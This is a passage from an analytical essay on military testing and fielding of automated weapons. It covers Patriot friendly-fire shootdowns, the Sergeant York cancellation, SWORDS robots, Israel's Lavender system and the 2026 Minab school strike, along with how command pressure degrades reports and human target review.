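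Delay can also lead to deaths in peacetime. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. It uses conventional software and terrain data, not machine learning. Engineers flew experimental versions in the 1980s, but the US Air Force didn't begin installing it across its operational F-16s until 2014. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, and supporters argue that earlier adoption would have saved others.

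They are probably right, though testing doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Limited funding and pilots' distrust of automatic control also held the system back. Flight tests helped engineers prevent needless interventions that might have led pilots to switch the system off. So although the case is good evidence that fielding a system late can lead to deaths, it only weakly supports the claim that less testing would have saved lives.

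Ukraine's experience also applies better to some bases than to others. A unit at the front may lose soldiers to drones every week. At many American bases, the immediate concern is surveillance, and civilians may be under the gun's fire. A surprise attack could change that quickly, but a commander at home usually has a weaker case for using an untested weapon than a commander at the front does.

### When waiting costs more lives than fielding

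A simplified, hypothetical calculation can make the trade-off clearer. Let *L* be the number of lives the gun would save each month, *q* the chance that it has a serious fault, and *H* the number of people that fault would kill before anyone fixed it. Suppose six months of testing would certainly find and fix the fault. Waiting costs 6*L* lives, and fielding now costs *qH* lives on average, so fielding now is better when

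6*L* > *qH*.

If *L* is 0.5 and *H* is 10, waiting leads to three deaths. With a 20 percent chance of a fault, fielding now leads to two deaths on average and is the better choice. With a 40 percent chance, it leads to four on average, and the army should wait. The two choices are equal at 30 percent.

The skipped test would have estimated *q*. Without it, the figure may come from the contractor, the program office or experience with similar guns. An official who wants to field the gun can choose 20 percent, and one who fears an accident can choose 40 percent, and neither would contradict any evidence. The high share of late programs with faults can't show which figure is right, because the test office chose those programs for being late.

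The benefit is uncertain too. Suppose the estimate of 0.5 lives saved a month assumes the gun destroys 86 percent of drones. If it destroys only 40 percent in service, and the lives saved fall in proportion, six months of use saves about 1.4 lives. Waiting is then better even if the chance of a fault is only 20 percent.

The army has at least two other options. It could test the gun for one month and continue for the other five only if testers find the fault. Suppose the short test catches an existing fault 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Or the army could field the gun at once, with a soldier approving each target while testing continues. Suppose this restricted use saves 0.3 lives a month instead of 0.5, and the soldier's checks reduce the number of deaths the fault would cause from ten to two. The table gives the expected deaths from the fault plus the lives lost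 through delay or restricted use.

| Choice | If the chance of a fault is 20% | If the chance of a fault is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Field without limits now | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Test for six months first | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Test for one month, then continue only if testers find the fault | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Field now with a soldier approving each target | 1.6 | 2.0 |

With these numbers, both compromises are better than fielding without limits or waiting six months, whichever estimate of *q* is right. The short test is valuable because it finds most faults quickly. If it caught an existing fault only 20 percent of the time, it would no longer beat the better of those two choices. Limited fielding depends just as heavily on the soldier, since one who approves everything would not reduce the toll at all.

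### Project Agincourt and combat as a test

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would speed up the adoption of drones and other autonomous systems. Owen West, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the one-year effort to prepare for the command. They will bring troops, engineers and companies together in short development cycles and move buying decisions closer to frontline units. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the Pentagon will use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to test systems and decide which to expand.

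"Evidence will decide outcomes", West and Strasiser wrote in an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, and the Pentagon will expand or cut systems based on their performance in competitions, exercises and combat. This could correct an old weakness in military buying, where programs survive because their paperwork is complete. But the letter gives no date for the start of operational testing.

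The project's other dates are firmer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to the president by January 7, 2027 and to have the command partly working by October 1. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the project's leaders expect the defense secretary to delegate the authorities he already has. The Army also aims to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and other systems by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review. An official who finds a serious fault in mid-2027 will therefore have to report it while the new command is trying to show progress.

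Congress might also change who judges the results. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget and its own authority over operational testing, so the testers would work for the commander who wants the equipment.

Combat is realistic, but it is a poor way to measure how often a weapon succeeds or to find its rare faults. Suppose a unit reports that its gun shot down 43 drones in a month. If 50 came within range, the gun destroyed 86 percent of them, but if 80 did, it destroyed only 54 percent. The unit may not know the total, because drones that pass unseen leave no record. A rare fault, such as firing at a friendly aircraft, may not appear until it kills someone. On a range, testers can look for such faults by flying friendly drones past a gun hundreds of times with nobody underneath.

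Combat evidence would be more useful if each gun automatically recorded every object it detected, including those it ignored, and if separate sensors counted the drones it missed. Someone outside the unit and the company should then analyze the records, because a company whose product the Pentagon may cut has a reason to count only the hits.

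## How command pressure changes reports and human checks

A general may never learn about the counter-drone gun's problem at dusk, even if every report is accurate. Suppose testers fly 300 friendly drones past the gun, 30 of them at dusk, and the gun fires at nine, all at dusk. The test officer logs a failure rate of 30 percent at dusk. The trial summary combines all the passes and gives a rate of 3 percent. The program office then tells its superiors that the gun does not fire at 97 percent of friendly drones. If the office's slides show green for anything above 95 percent, the general sees a green box.

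A general can't read every test log, so other people have to summarize them. Each person who shortens the report chooses what to leave out, and a superior's deadline can influence that choice. If four people in a row each have an 80 percent chance of passing on a warning about a system's performance at dusk, it reaches the general only about 41 percent of the time. A simple safeguard is to require every summary to give the worst result next to the average.

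### Reports that nobody believes

In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, two retired officers at the US Army War College, looked at what officers do when they can't meet their orders and can't admit it. Wong and Gerras cite an earlier count of 297 days of mandatory training that company commanders had to fit into 256 available days. To learn how units coped, they talked with scores of officers and some civilians, from captains to Pentagon staff and former brigade commanders.

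Many officers interviewed first denied ever filing a false report, but after about 20 minutes they usually described examples. Squads would have their smartest soldier take an online course nine times, once for each member. A captain's unit reported for months that 90 percent of its vehicles were ready, although he knew they would break down if ordered to move. A colonel described readiness ratings for partner forces that fell when a new American unit arrived and rose to green when it was about to leave. This is the example closest to a fielding decision, because the ratings followed the American unit's schedule more than the partner's ability.

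Pentagon staff officers said they knew the reported data was wrong. But a general who distrusts every report still can't tell which favorable rating hides a fault, such as a system that fails at dusk. Wong and Gerras explain false reporting partly by "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. For example, ticking a box on a form feels less like lying than telling a superior the same thing face to face.

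The study did not count false reports or randomly sample officers, so it can't show how common false reporting was. The Army may also have changed since 2015. Most of the study's examples concern training and paperwork, and a test officer may be more careful about a fault that could kill someone.

Some of the examples came from combat, however, where units in Iraq and Afghanistan had to describe each contact with the enemy on a slide. Some units stopped reporting contacts to avoid the work, and one captain described pasting in old slides from similar incidents. Developers who trained an AI system on such records would give it a distorted picture of the war, and testers using test data from the same records might not notice the distortion.

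### The V-22 maintenance records

A more serious example, which did not involve AI, came from a Marine Corps squadron that flew the V-22 Osprey in 2000 and 2001. The Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Two crashed in 2000, killing 23 Marines, while the Pentagon was preparing to decide on full production. Poor maintenance figures would have strengthened the case against the aircraft.

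In January 2001 an anonymous letter writer sent officials a recording of the squadron's commander telling his Marines that they had to lie about the aircraft's readiness because the program was in danger. The Marine Corps removed him from command that month and later disciplined him. Investigators confirmed that the squadron falsified records, but they did not find that this caused either crash.

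The case shows that a threat to a program can lead an officer to order false data, even shortly after fatal accidents. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the fraud was exposed only because someone made a recording. A squadron commander also had unusual control over the figures. Automatic records that outsiders analyze would be harder to falsify, although a unit could still keep poor results out of them by leaving the gun switched off on difficult evenings.

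### How a known fault becomes normal

Pressure can also change what people believe about a fault. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. On several earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design allowed for no such damage, but after each safe return, engineers and managers came to see a little more of it as acceptable. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

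Vaughan's main point is that most of these people followed the rules. They reviewed the damage and wrote down their reasons. But they compared each flight with the last one instead of with the original design, so the limit on acceptable damage rose a little at a time.

The same could happen with the ban on flying friendly drones at dusk. A commander makes one exception for an urgent mission, and nothing goes wrong. After 20 evenings of exceptions without an accident, the ban looks overcautious. Suppose the commander first thought it equally likely that the fault would kill someone on one evening in 100 or on one in 10,000. Even at the higher rate, there is an 82 percent chance of no deaths in 20 evenings. The commander should therefore lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to about 45 percent.

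Experience would lower the probability of the higher rate slowly, to about 5 percent after 300 evenings without a death. The commander could learn faster by counting the times the gun fired at a friendly drone, not just the deaths. An evening when the gun fires at a friendly drone and the bullets land in an empty field counts as a success in the accident statistics, even though it is new evidence of the fault.

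### Seconds per decision

When a human check is the main safeguard, commanders can weaken it simply by asking for more. Suppose a headquarters has *R* reviewers, each of whom spends *h* hours a day checking targets, and it wants *N* targets a day. If one person checks each target, the time available is

*t* = 3,600 × *R* × *h* / *N* seconds.

If five reviewers have eight hours to review 600 targets, they can spend 240 seconds on each. If the commander doubles the quota, or asks for a second reviewer on each target without adding staff, each review gets 120 seconds. If a proper check, with recent images and a search for nearby schools and hospitals, takes 20 minutes, the five reviewers can do only 120 a day, enough for one in five of the original 600 targets. The paperwork stays the same because the procedure still requires a person to approve every target.

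American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's rate was about one target every 86 seconds. This isn't how long each decision took, because many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared many of the targets before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Faster tools make strikes safer if the time saved goes into checking targets, but they don't help reviewers if it goes into striking more of them.

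In two experiments, people making quick decisions relied heavily on unreliable advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested 558 participants, who saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then identified one of them from memory and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their answer about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 percent. The participants were not trained soldiers, and because they all worked quickly, the experiments do not show how much of their reliance on the robot was caused by time pressure.

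In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Rieger and Manzey gave participants either 9 or 4.5 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage, alone or with an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before the search, the shorter time worsened results both for participants with the aid and for those working alone. When the advice came after participants had looked, the shorter time worsened results only for those working alone. Participants with the aid also mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself, so they must sometimes have rejected good advice.

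Although the second experiment involved luggage rather than battlefield targets, it suggests that reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This takes time, so a commander who needs 600 targets by midnight may be the first to drop the practice. Reviewers also need enough time to act when they disagree with the machine. Patriot missile crews lacked that time in 2003.

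### Israel's Lavender system

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in the Israeli magazine +972 in April, is the best-known account of a human check under pressure. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about the machine-learning system that gives the article its name. They said the system rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspects.

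The officers said the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred people on it and found that about 90 percent were linked to Hamas. Because the sample came from the list, the 10 percent error rate was probably a share of the people listed, not of everyone the system had assessed. If that rate held for all 37,000 people listed, about 3,700 had no link to Hamas. With a sample of 300, chance alone means the true share of correct names could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 93 percent. The officers also said commanders lowered the score needed to put someone on the list, and the sample couldn't show whether the error rate would hold when they did.

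One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because Hamas's armed wing has no women. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake. It would miss a male police officer or a man who shared a militant's name, and the sources described both errors. The officers said superiors kept demanding more targets, which would explain why the checks stayed short.

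The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and its own rules. A week after the +972 article, *The Guardian* reported on a 2023 video in which the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool that found new suspects by comparing people with known militants. He said the unit had used it in Gaza in 2021. His account makes the denial hard to accept in its broadest form, but he also said that people made the final decisions, and he did not discuss the checks used after October 2023.

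The figures of 20 seconds per review and a 10 percent error rate therefore still depend on anonymous sources. The six officers are more credible because they described their own work and admitted their part in it, but they can't show how every unit behaved. The military could settle much of the dispute by publishing its error rates and average review time.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. The Straits Times article *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

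There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards next to the school on the same day, and experts judged fragments to be consistent with a Tomahawk, as Just Security describes. No other country in the war is known to have the missile. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial US military inquiry found American forces were likely responsible. In a non-binding report, a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

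The Pentagon had not published its own findings by mid-October, and its officials planned to withhold them until after the November elections. Explanations of why the school became a target therefore come mostly from anonymous officials, who agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of the Guards' compound. An analyst recorded in 2019 that the site had changed, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. The database still listed the building as military seven years later. That part of the failure came from poor record-keeping, which began long before anyone was under pressure to prepare for this war.

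Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about targets was badly out of date, and two of them said the reason was "expediency". A site with such a warning needed a senior officer's approval before it could go on the strike list, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of the same reporting. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary by China's state news agency, adds that Pentagon leaders had pressed lower-ranking officers for targets before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts short of time updated intelligence on missile launchers and aircraft first.

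That order of work was reasonable, since a launcher can move and can kill American troops. But it left fixed, less urgent sites unchecked, where waiting would have done the least harm because a building would still have been there a week later. Commanders could have struck the launchers on the first day and kept every site with an expired record off the list until someone had looked at a new photograph, though they might have lost some surprise.

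There were also fewer people to object. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one after cuts that Hegseth ordered. If the team had to check 1,000 targets in a day, ten people working around the clock could spend about 14 minutes on each, while one person could spend 86 seconds. No public account shows that the team would have checked every target, so its role in this strike is uncertain.

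AI's role is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven reportedly also drew on Anthropic's language model Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI or other software was to blame. Officials later told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding defects in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

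Public evidence doesn't show that an AI system chose the school or that its software malfunctioned. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because trusting software to do a check it was never meant to do is a human error. Testers could expose that error by planting outdated records, as in the tests suggested for Agent Network. After the strike became known, Palantir built tools to recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies, according to Hindustan Times.

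### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April, a few weeks after the strike. The revision adds material on reducing civilian harm and a chapter on the future of targeting. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision came from a process lasting several years, and it isn't clear whether it reflects lessons from Iran.

In that chapter, the military expects people to monitor actions that AI starts, instead of starting each action themselves. It also says it "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". But the doctrine doesn't include the ethical guidelines it calls for, and the published accounts mention no minimum review time or limit on targets per reviewer. The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

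More automation could prevent some errors. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The military also expects AI to verify data by comparing several sources. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab, but commanders could have overridden the flag, as they reportedly overrode the warnings about old data.

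When people monitor strikes instead of starting them, a shortage of reviewers leads to unchecked strikes rather than delays. The five reviewers in the earlier example can properly check 120 of 600 targets a day. If a person has to start each strike and insists on a proper check, the other 480 targets wait, but if the software starts each strike unless a person objects, those 480 strikes go ahead unchecked. The commander will notice if the shortage slows the campaign, but unchecked strikes reveal it only when one hits the wrong building. The military could prevent this by limiting how many actions the software may start per reviewer per hour, but the limit would also slow the strikes that the doctrine is meant to speed up.

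## Why some faulty systems stay in service and others are withdrawn

The US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people, and the Army still relies on it. The Sergeant York, a computer-aimed anti-aircraft gun, was never used in a war, and the defense secretary canceled it in 1985. Both had done badly in tests, so poor results alone don't explain why only the Patriot stayed in service. Other possible reasons include what troops could have used instead, who knew about the faults and who had the power to decide. Neither system used machine learning, and soldiers remotely controlled the armed robots the Army sent to Iraq in 2007. These older cases are still relevant because officials had to decide what to do with machines that sometimes did things their operators had not intended.

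### Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system doesn't fire until an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

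Developers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in the lower sky, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are easier to confuse. Hawley's early studies found its software too "brittle" for this, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 with guidance that crews not use the automatic mode.

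In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls, but Patriot hit no friendly aircraft, and the Army left the war confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode and tried to persuade the people who developed the system and its training, but he writes that he "got nowhere". The Army later reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

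There were more warnings in tests over the following years. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that Patriot kept targeting friendly planes in trials with real aircraft and soldiers at the controls. He said it would have shot them down if the missiles had been live. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, described a related fault. "Identification friend or foe" (IFF), the equipment that lets an aircraft answer a coded radio query, had performed poorly in many training exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had gathered the support to fix it.

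Neither source reports how often the mistakes happened. Testers, exercise staff and at least one Army researcher knew about them before 2003, but it is less clear how much the commanders who took Patriot to war knew.

### The two shootdowns of 2003

Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew thought they were the target and fired in self-defense, killing both airmen. According to Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), the British board of inquiry found a fault in the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system that the airmen didn't know about, and problems with how Patriot classified targets. A British government report, quoted by The Register (2004), also described the Patriot crew as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short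 of equipment that could have helped them identify the Tornado.

As a safeguard, commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On April 2, electromagnetic interference created a false track of a ballistic missile on the radar. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Patriot's newest interceptors search for the target themselves in the last part of their flight. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

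The safeguard failed because a single order both readied the launchers and released the shot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) partly supports him. It said operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as one of four cases to support a theory that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents.

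Patriot's failure rate looks very different when measured per engagement than when measured per flight. US units fired in eleven engagements and hit friendly aircraft in two of them, or 18 percent, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, so Patriot shot down about one flight in 20,500. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was lower than that, testers would need about 61,000 flights past a battery without a mistake. No test program could run that many. But tests and exercises before the war had shown that the fault existed, even if they couldn't show how often it would kill someone.

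The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack much better than the war crews fought, in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Batteries also had poor links to other radars and headquarters, so a crew often had nobody to ask. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

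### Why the Army kept Patriot

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, barred them from firing without its specific approval for each shot, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get approval, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot "out of the fight". No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but if there had been another attack, troops might have died while a crew waited for permission.

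Withdrawing Patriot permanently would have been much more dangerous. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged, and probably the ninth. None of the nine caused deaths or damage. Patriot's planned successor, MEADS, was not due to replace it fully until around 2015, so the panel advised the Army to keep Patriot in good condition. The United States never fielded MEADS, and in 2020 DOT&E, the operational test office, was still reporting on tests of Patriot upgrades. The Washington Times (September 2026) described a shortage of interceptors and reported that Germany wanted permission to build its own.

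The Army added checks before a Patriot launch, trained crews on situations like those of 2003, and taught them to question the system's classifications. The Defense Science Board also recommended better IFF equipment, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and software that gives operators more control. By 2005, DOT&E was calling for a Patriot battalion to be evaluated in simulations with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft.

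In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still left their posts before they became really proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when the test departed from its script. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 and may be inclined to see his warnings confirmed. But the Defense Science Board, which had no such stake, also concluded that crews relied too much on the automatic mode.

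The case for keeping Patriot was strong, but it doesn't justify the way the Army used it before the war. The Army could have kept the automatic mode for ballistic missiles and required a person to approve every other shot. That might have given the Tornado crew a better chance of surviving, although the operators also believed they were under attack. It would not have saved Lieutenant White, because Patriot had misclassified the false track as a ballistic missile.

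### Sergeant York

The Sergeant York was meant to protect tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It had two 40-millimeter guns on a tank chassis, with a radar and a computer to aim them, and the Army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) explains how the program continued for years despite poor results.

The Army wanted the gun in six and a half years, about half the usual time. It left the two competing contractors largely alone, limited who could see their data, and postponed most realistic testing until after production began. To reduce the risk, it told them to use proven parts, such as existing radars. But making these parts work together was much harder than the Army expected. When the prototypes arrived for testing in 1980, both were less mature than planned. GAO had already advised the Army to develop both further before choosing, but the Army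 picked Ford Aerospace's version and signed a contract in May 1981.

The Army's contract with Ford gave it the option to buy three batches of guns, one a year, at prices set in advance. The options fell due on fixed dates, whether or not the gun had passed any test. In the winter of 1981–82, a trial showed that Ford had not corrected all the faults, but Army and Pentagon officials approved the first batch in May. The prototype then failed three times to show that it was ready for production, and the Army's test agencies abandoned the trial. The Army still bought the second batch, bringing the total to 146 guns.

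Officials repeatedly told GAO that delay would mean losing good prices, which GAO credits with holding down costs. But those prices also made it expensive to wait for the missing tests, which would have shown whether the gun worked and therefore whether the low price was a saving.

The program began to lose support in 1984. The first production gun arrived five months late, and the under secretary of defense for research told the Army not to buy the third batch without solid test results. A trial that July was too small and unrealistic to be conclusive. In September, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger removed production money from the next budget until the gun had gone through tougher tests. According to Time, Congress would fund the program only if Weinberger certified that the gun met or exceeded the performance specifications in its contract.

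### The 1985 tests and their four readings

The first of the new tests checked the gun against the specifications in its contract. The gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or 87 percent, but Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 shortfalls particularly significant. For example, the system that powered and moved the gun was supposed to run for 260 hours between failures but ran for only 36. Given these results, Weinberger could hardly have signed the certificate Congress wanted.

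The second test was a simulated battle. The Army judged the new gun by how many friendly vehicles and troops survived, compared with the same force protected by the Vulcan, the gun it was to replace. To pass, the new gun had to reduce losses by 27 to 36 percent. The testers completed 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. Four groups of officials then read the same data.

| Who evaluated the test | How they did it | Conclusion |
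|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation center | Gave most weight to more than 1,200 chances to engage an aircraft | Ineffective |
| Army operational test agency | Left out trials in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat | Met the criterion, which had limitations |
| Office of the Army secretary | Used the results of the trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with no mention of the limitations |
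| Pentagon's operational test office | Reviewed the Army's data independently | Ineffective, and only a marginal improvement |

Within the Army, the verdict became more favorable at each level. The Pentagon disputed that reading, telling GAO that the first evaluation was never meant to be final and that the last one used fuller and more valid data. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the last evaluation omitted a limitation that appeared in the earlier ones.

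None of the evaluators had ideal evidence. The Army's own evaluators complained that 51 trials was a small number. Many of the 1,200 chances to engage an aircraft came from the same half-hour, with the same crew and weather, so they provided much less evidence than 1,200 independent trials would have. John Krings, the head of the new test office, had told a congressman that "significant" limitations affected a separate live-fire test, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The evidence on reliability was clearer. The gun was supposed to be ready for use 90 percent of the time, but it was ready at most 64 percent of the time, and about 33 percent once evaluators counted waits for parts and paperwork.

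The Army and Pentagon officials also disagreed about the test criterion. In the final test, pilots playing the Soviet side could hover up to six kilometers from their targets, beyond the gun's effective range. Stars and Stripes (1985) reported that the Army argued real pilots could rarely hit anything from that distance over Europe's cloudy, rolling country, but that Pentagon officials overruled it. If the Army was right, the test made the gun look worse than it would have been in war, but the distance doesn't explain why the gun broke down so often.

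### What made the cancellation possible

Weinberger canceled the program on August 27, 1985. He said the gun's improvements over existing defenses were marginal and "not worth the additional cost", according to another Los Angeles Times (1985) report. The Army had asked for $417.5 million for the next 117 guns, on top of the $1.8 billion already spent, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported two days later.

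Five days earlier, Army officials had urged Weinberger to finish the guns for which contractors had already made many of the parts. The Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986) reports their argument that another $200 million would give the Army a total of 263 guns, including those already delivered, and that ending the contracts was likely to cost about the same. The Army compared future costs and left out the money already spent, so its argument was not a simple sunk-cost fallacy. The remaining 200 or so guns would have been cheap, at roughly $1 million each. But the Army would also have had to pay for crews, repairs and spare parts for decades, and units might have relied on a gun that was out of order most of the time.

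Weinberger could reject the advice because he had a second opinion from the operational test office. Congress had created the office two years before, and its evaluators didn't work for the Army, which wanted the gun. Without them, he would have had only the Army's official position that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan. Congress had also made funding depend on a certificate, so the program would lose its money unless Weinberger acted to save it.

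The timing also made the gun easier to withdraw. The Army had received only 64 guns, no unit depended on them, and the United States was not at war with any country that flew Soviet helicopters. The low prices covered only the first three batches, so the next contract would probably have cost more. Ford, the manufacturer, also put up little resistance. Dina Rasor, whose organization campaigned against the gun, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that Ford's lobbying was "less than vigorous".

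People close to the decision disagreed about Weinberger's motives. One official told the newspaper that the political controversy had left Weinberger no choice. Critics in Congress had attacked the gun for years, and Representative Denny Smith accused the Army of faking some results, in part by fitting target drones with radar reflectors, according to Defense Media Network. Weinberger later said that "the system was not going to work". Both explanations are plausible, because the bad results caused much of the controversy.

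### The armed robots in Iraq

In the summer of 2007, the Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. Each was a small vehicle armed with a light machine gun, and a soldier steered it and fired the gun from a terminal. The robots could have gone around corners and into buildings ahead of troops, but they stayed behind sandbags, and there is no record that any of them fired at an enemy.

Accounts conflict on why the Army grounded its SWORDS armed robots. In April 2008 *Popular Mechanics* reported that the Army had pulled them off the battlefield after a gun began to move without a command. The story relied on remarks by Kevin Fahey, the Army executive in charge of ground combat systems. Fahey then told Danger Room that SWORDS was still deployed (*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, 2008). Cynthia Black, a spokesperson for the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story of the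 moving gun "an urban legend".

Black acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification in 2006. She blamed one on a loose wire and another on a broken solder joint, and said the company had since duplicated the wiring and double-soldered the connections. In the third, engineers left the robot running on a steep slope for two and a half hours. Its motor overheated and shut down, and the robot slid downhill.

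Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* gives a different account, in which Fahey told a robotics conference that the turret had moved on its own and that "everybody lost confidence in it", although the gun had never fired by itself. Magnuson's later column, *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, says that the chassis moved, not the turret, during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. The commander in Iraq then ordered troops to use them only in fixed positions.

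The robots evidently stayed in Iraq, so the original report that they had been withdrawn was wrong. But Foster-Miller claimed that all the movements happened before the certification in 2006, which doesn't fit with one that happened shortly before the deployment in 2007. The Army could have settled the matter by publishing the incident reports, but it never fully explained what happened.

Besides safety concerns, a lack of money and tactics held the robots back. The Army had approved 80 more under an urgent release, but in August 2007, months before the stories about moving guns, a spokesman said limited funding was holding them up (*Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready*, 2007). The Army's robotics office later cited both unsolved technical issues and a lack of money, in a statement quoted in *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010). The Army also had no tactics for armed robots, and Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller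 vice president, said it couldn't develop any without enough robots to train with.

Quinn also asked why anyone would use a robot that couldn't move when a gun on a tripod would do. The restriction removed the danger of a robot driving or sliding into someone, but it also removed most of the robot's value. Because SWORDS stayed behind sandbags, the Army learned little about whether Foster-Miller's repairs had worked.

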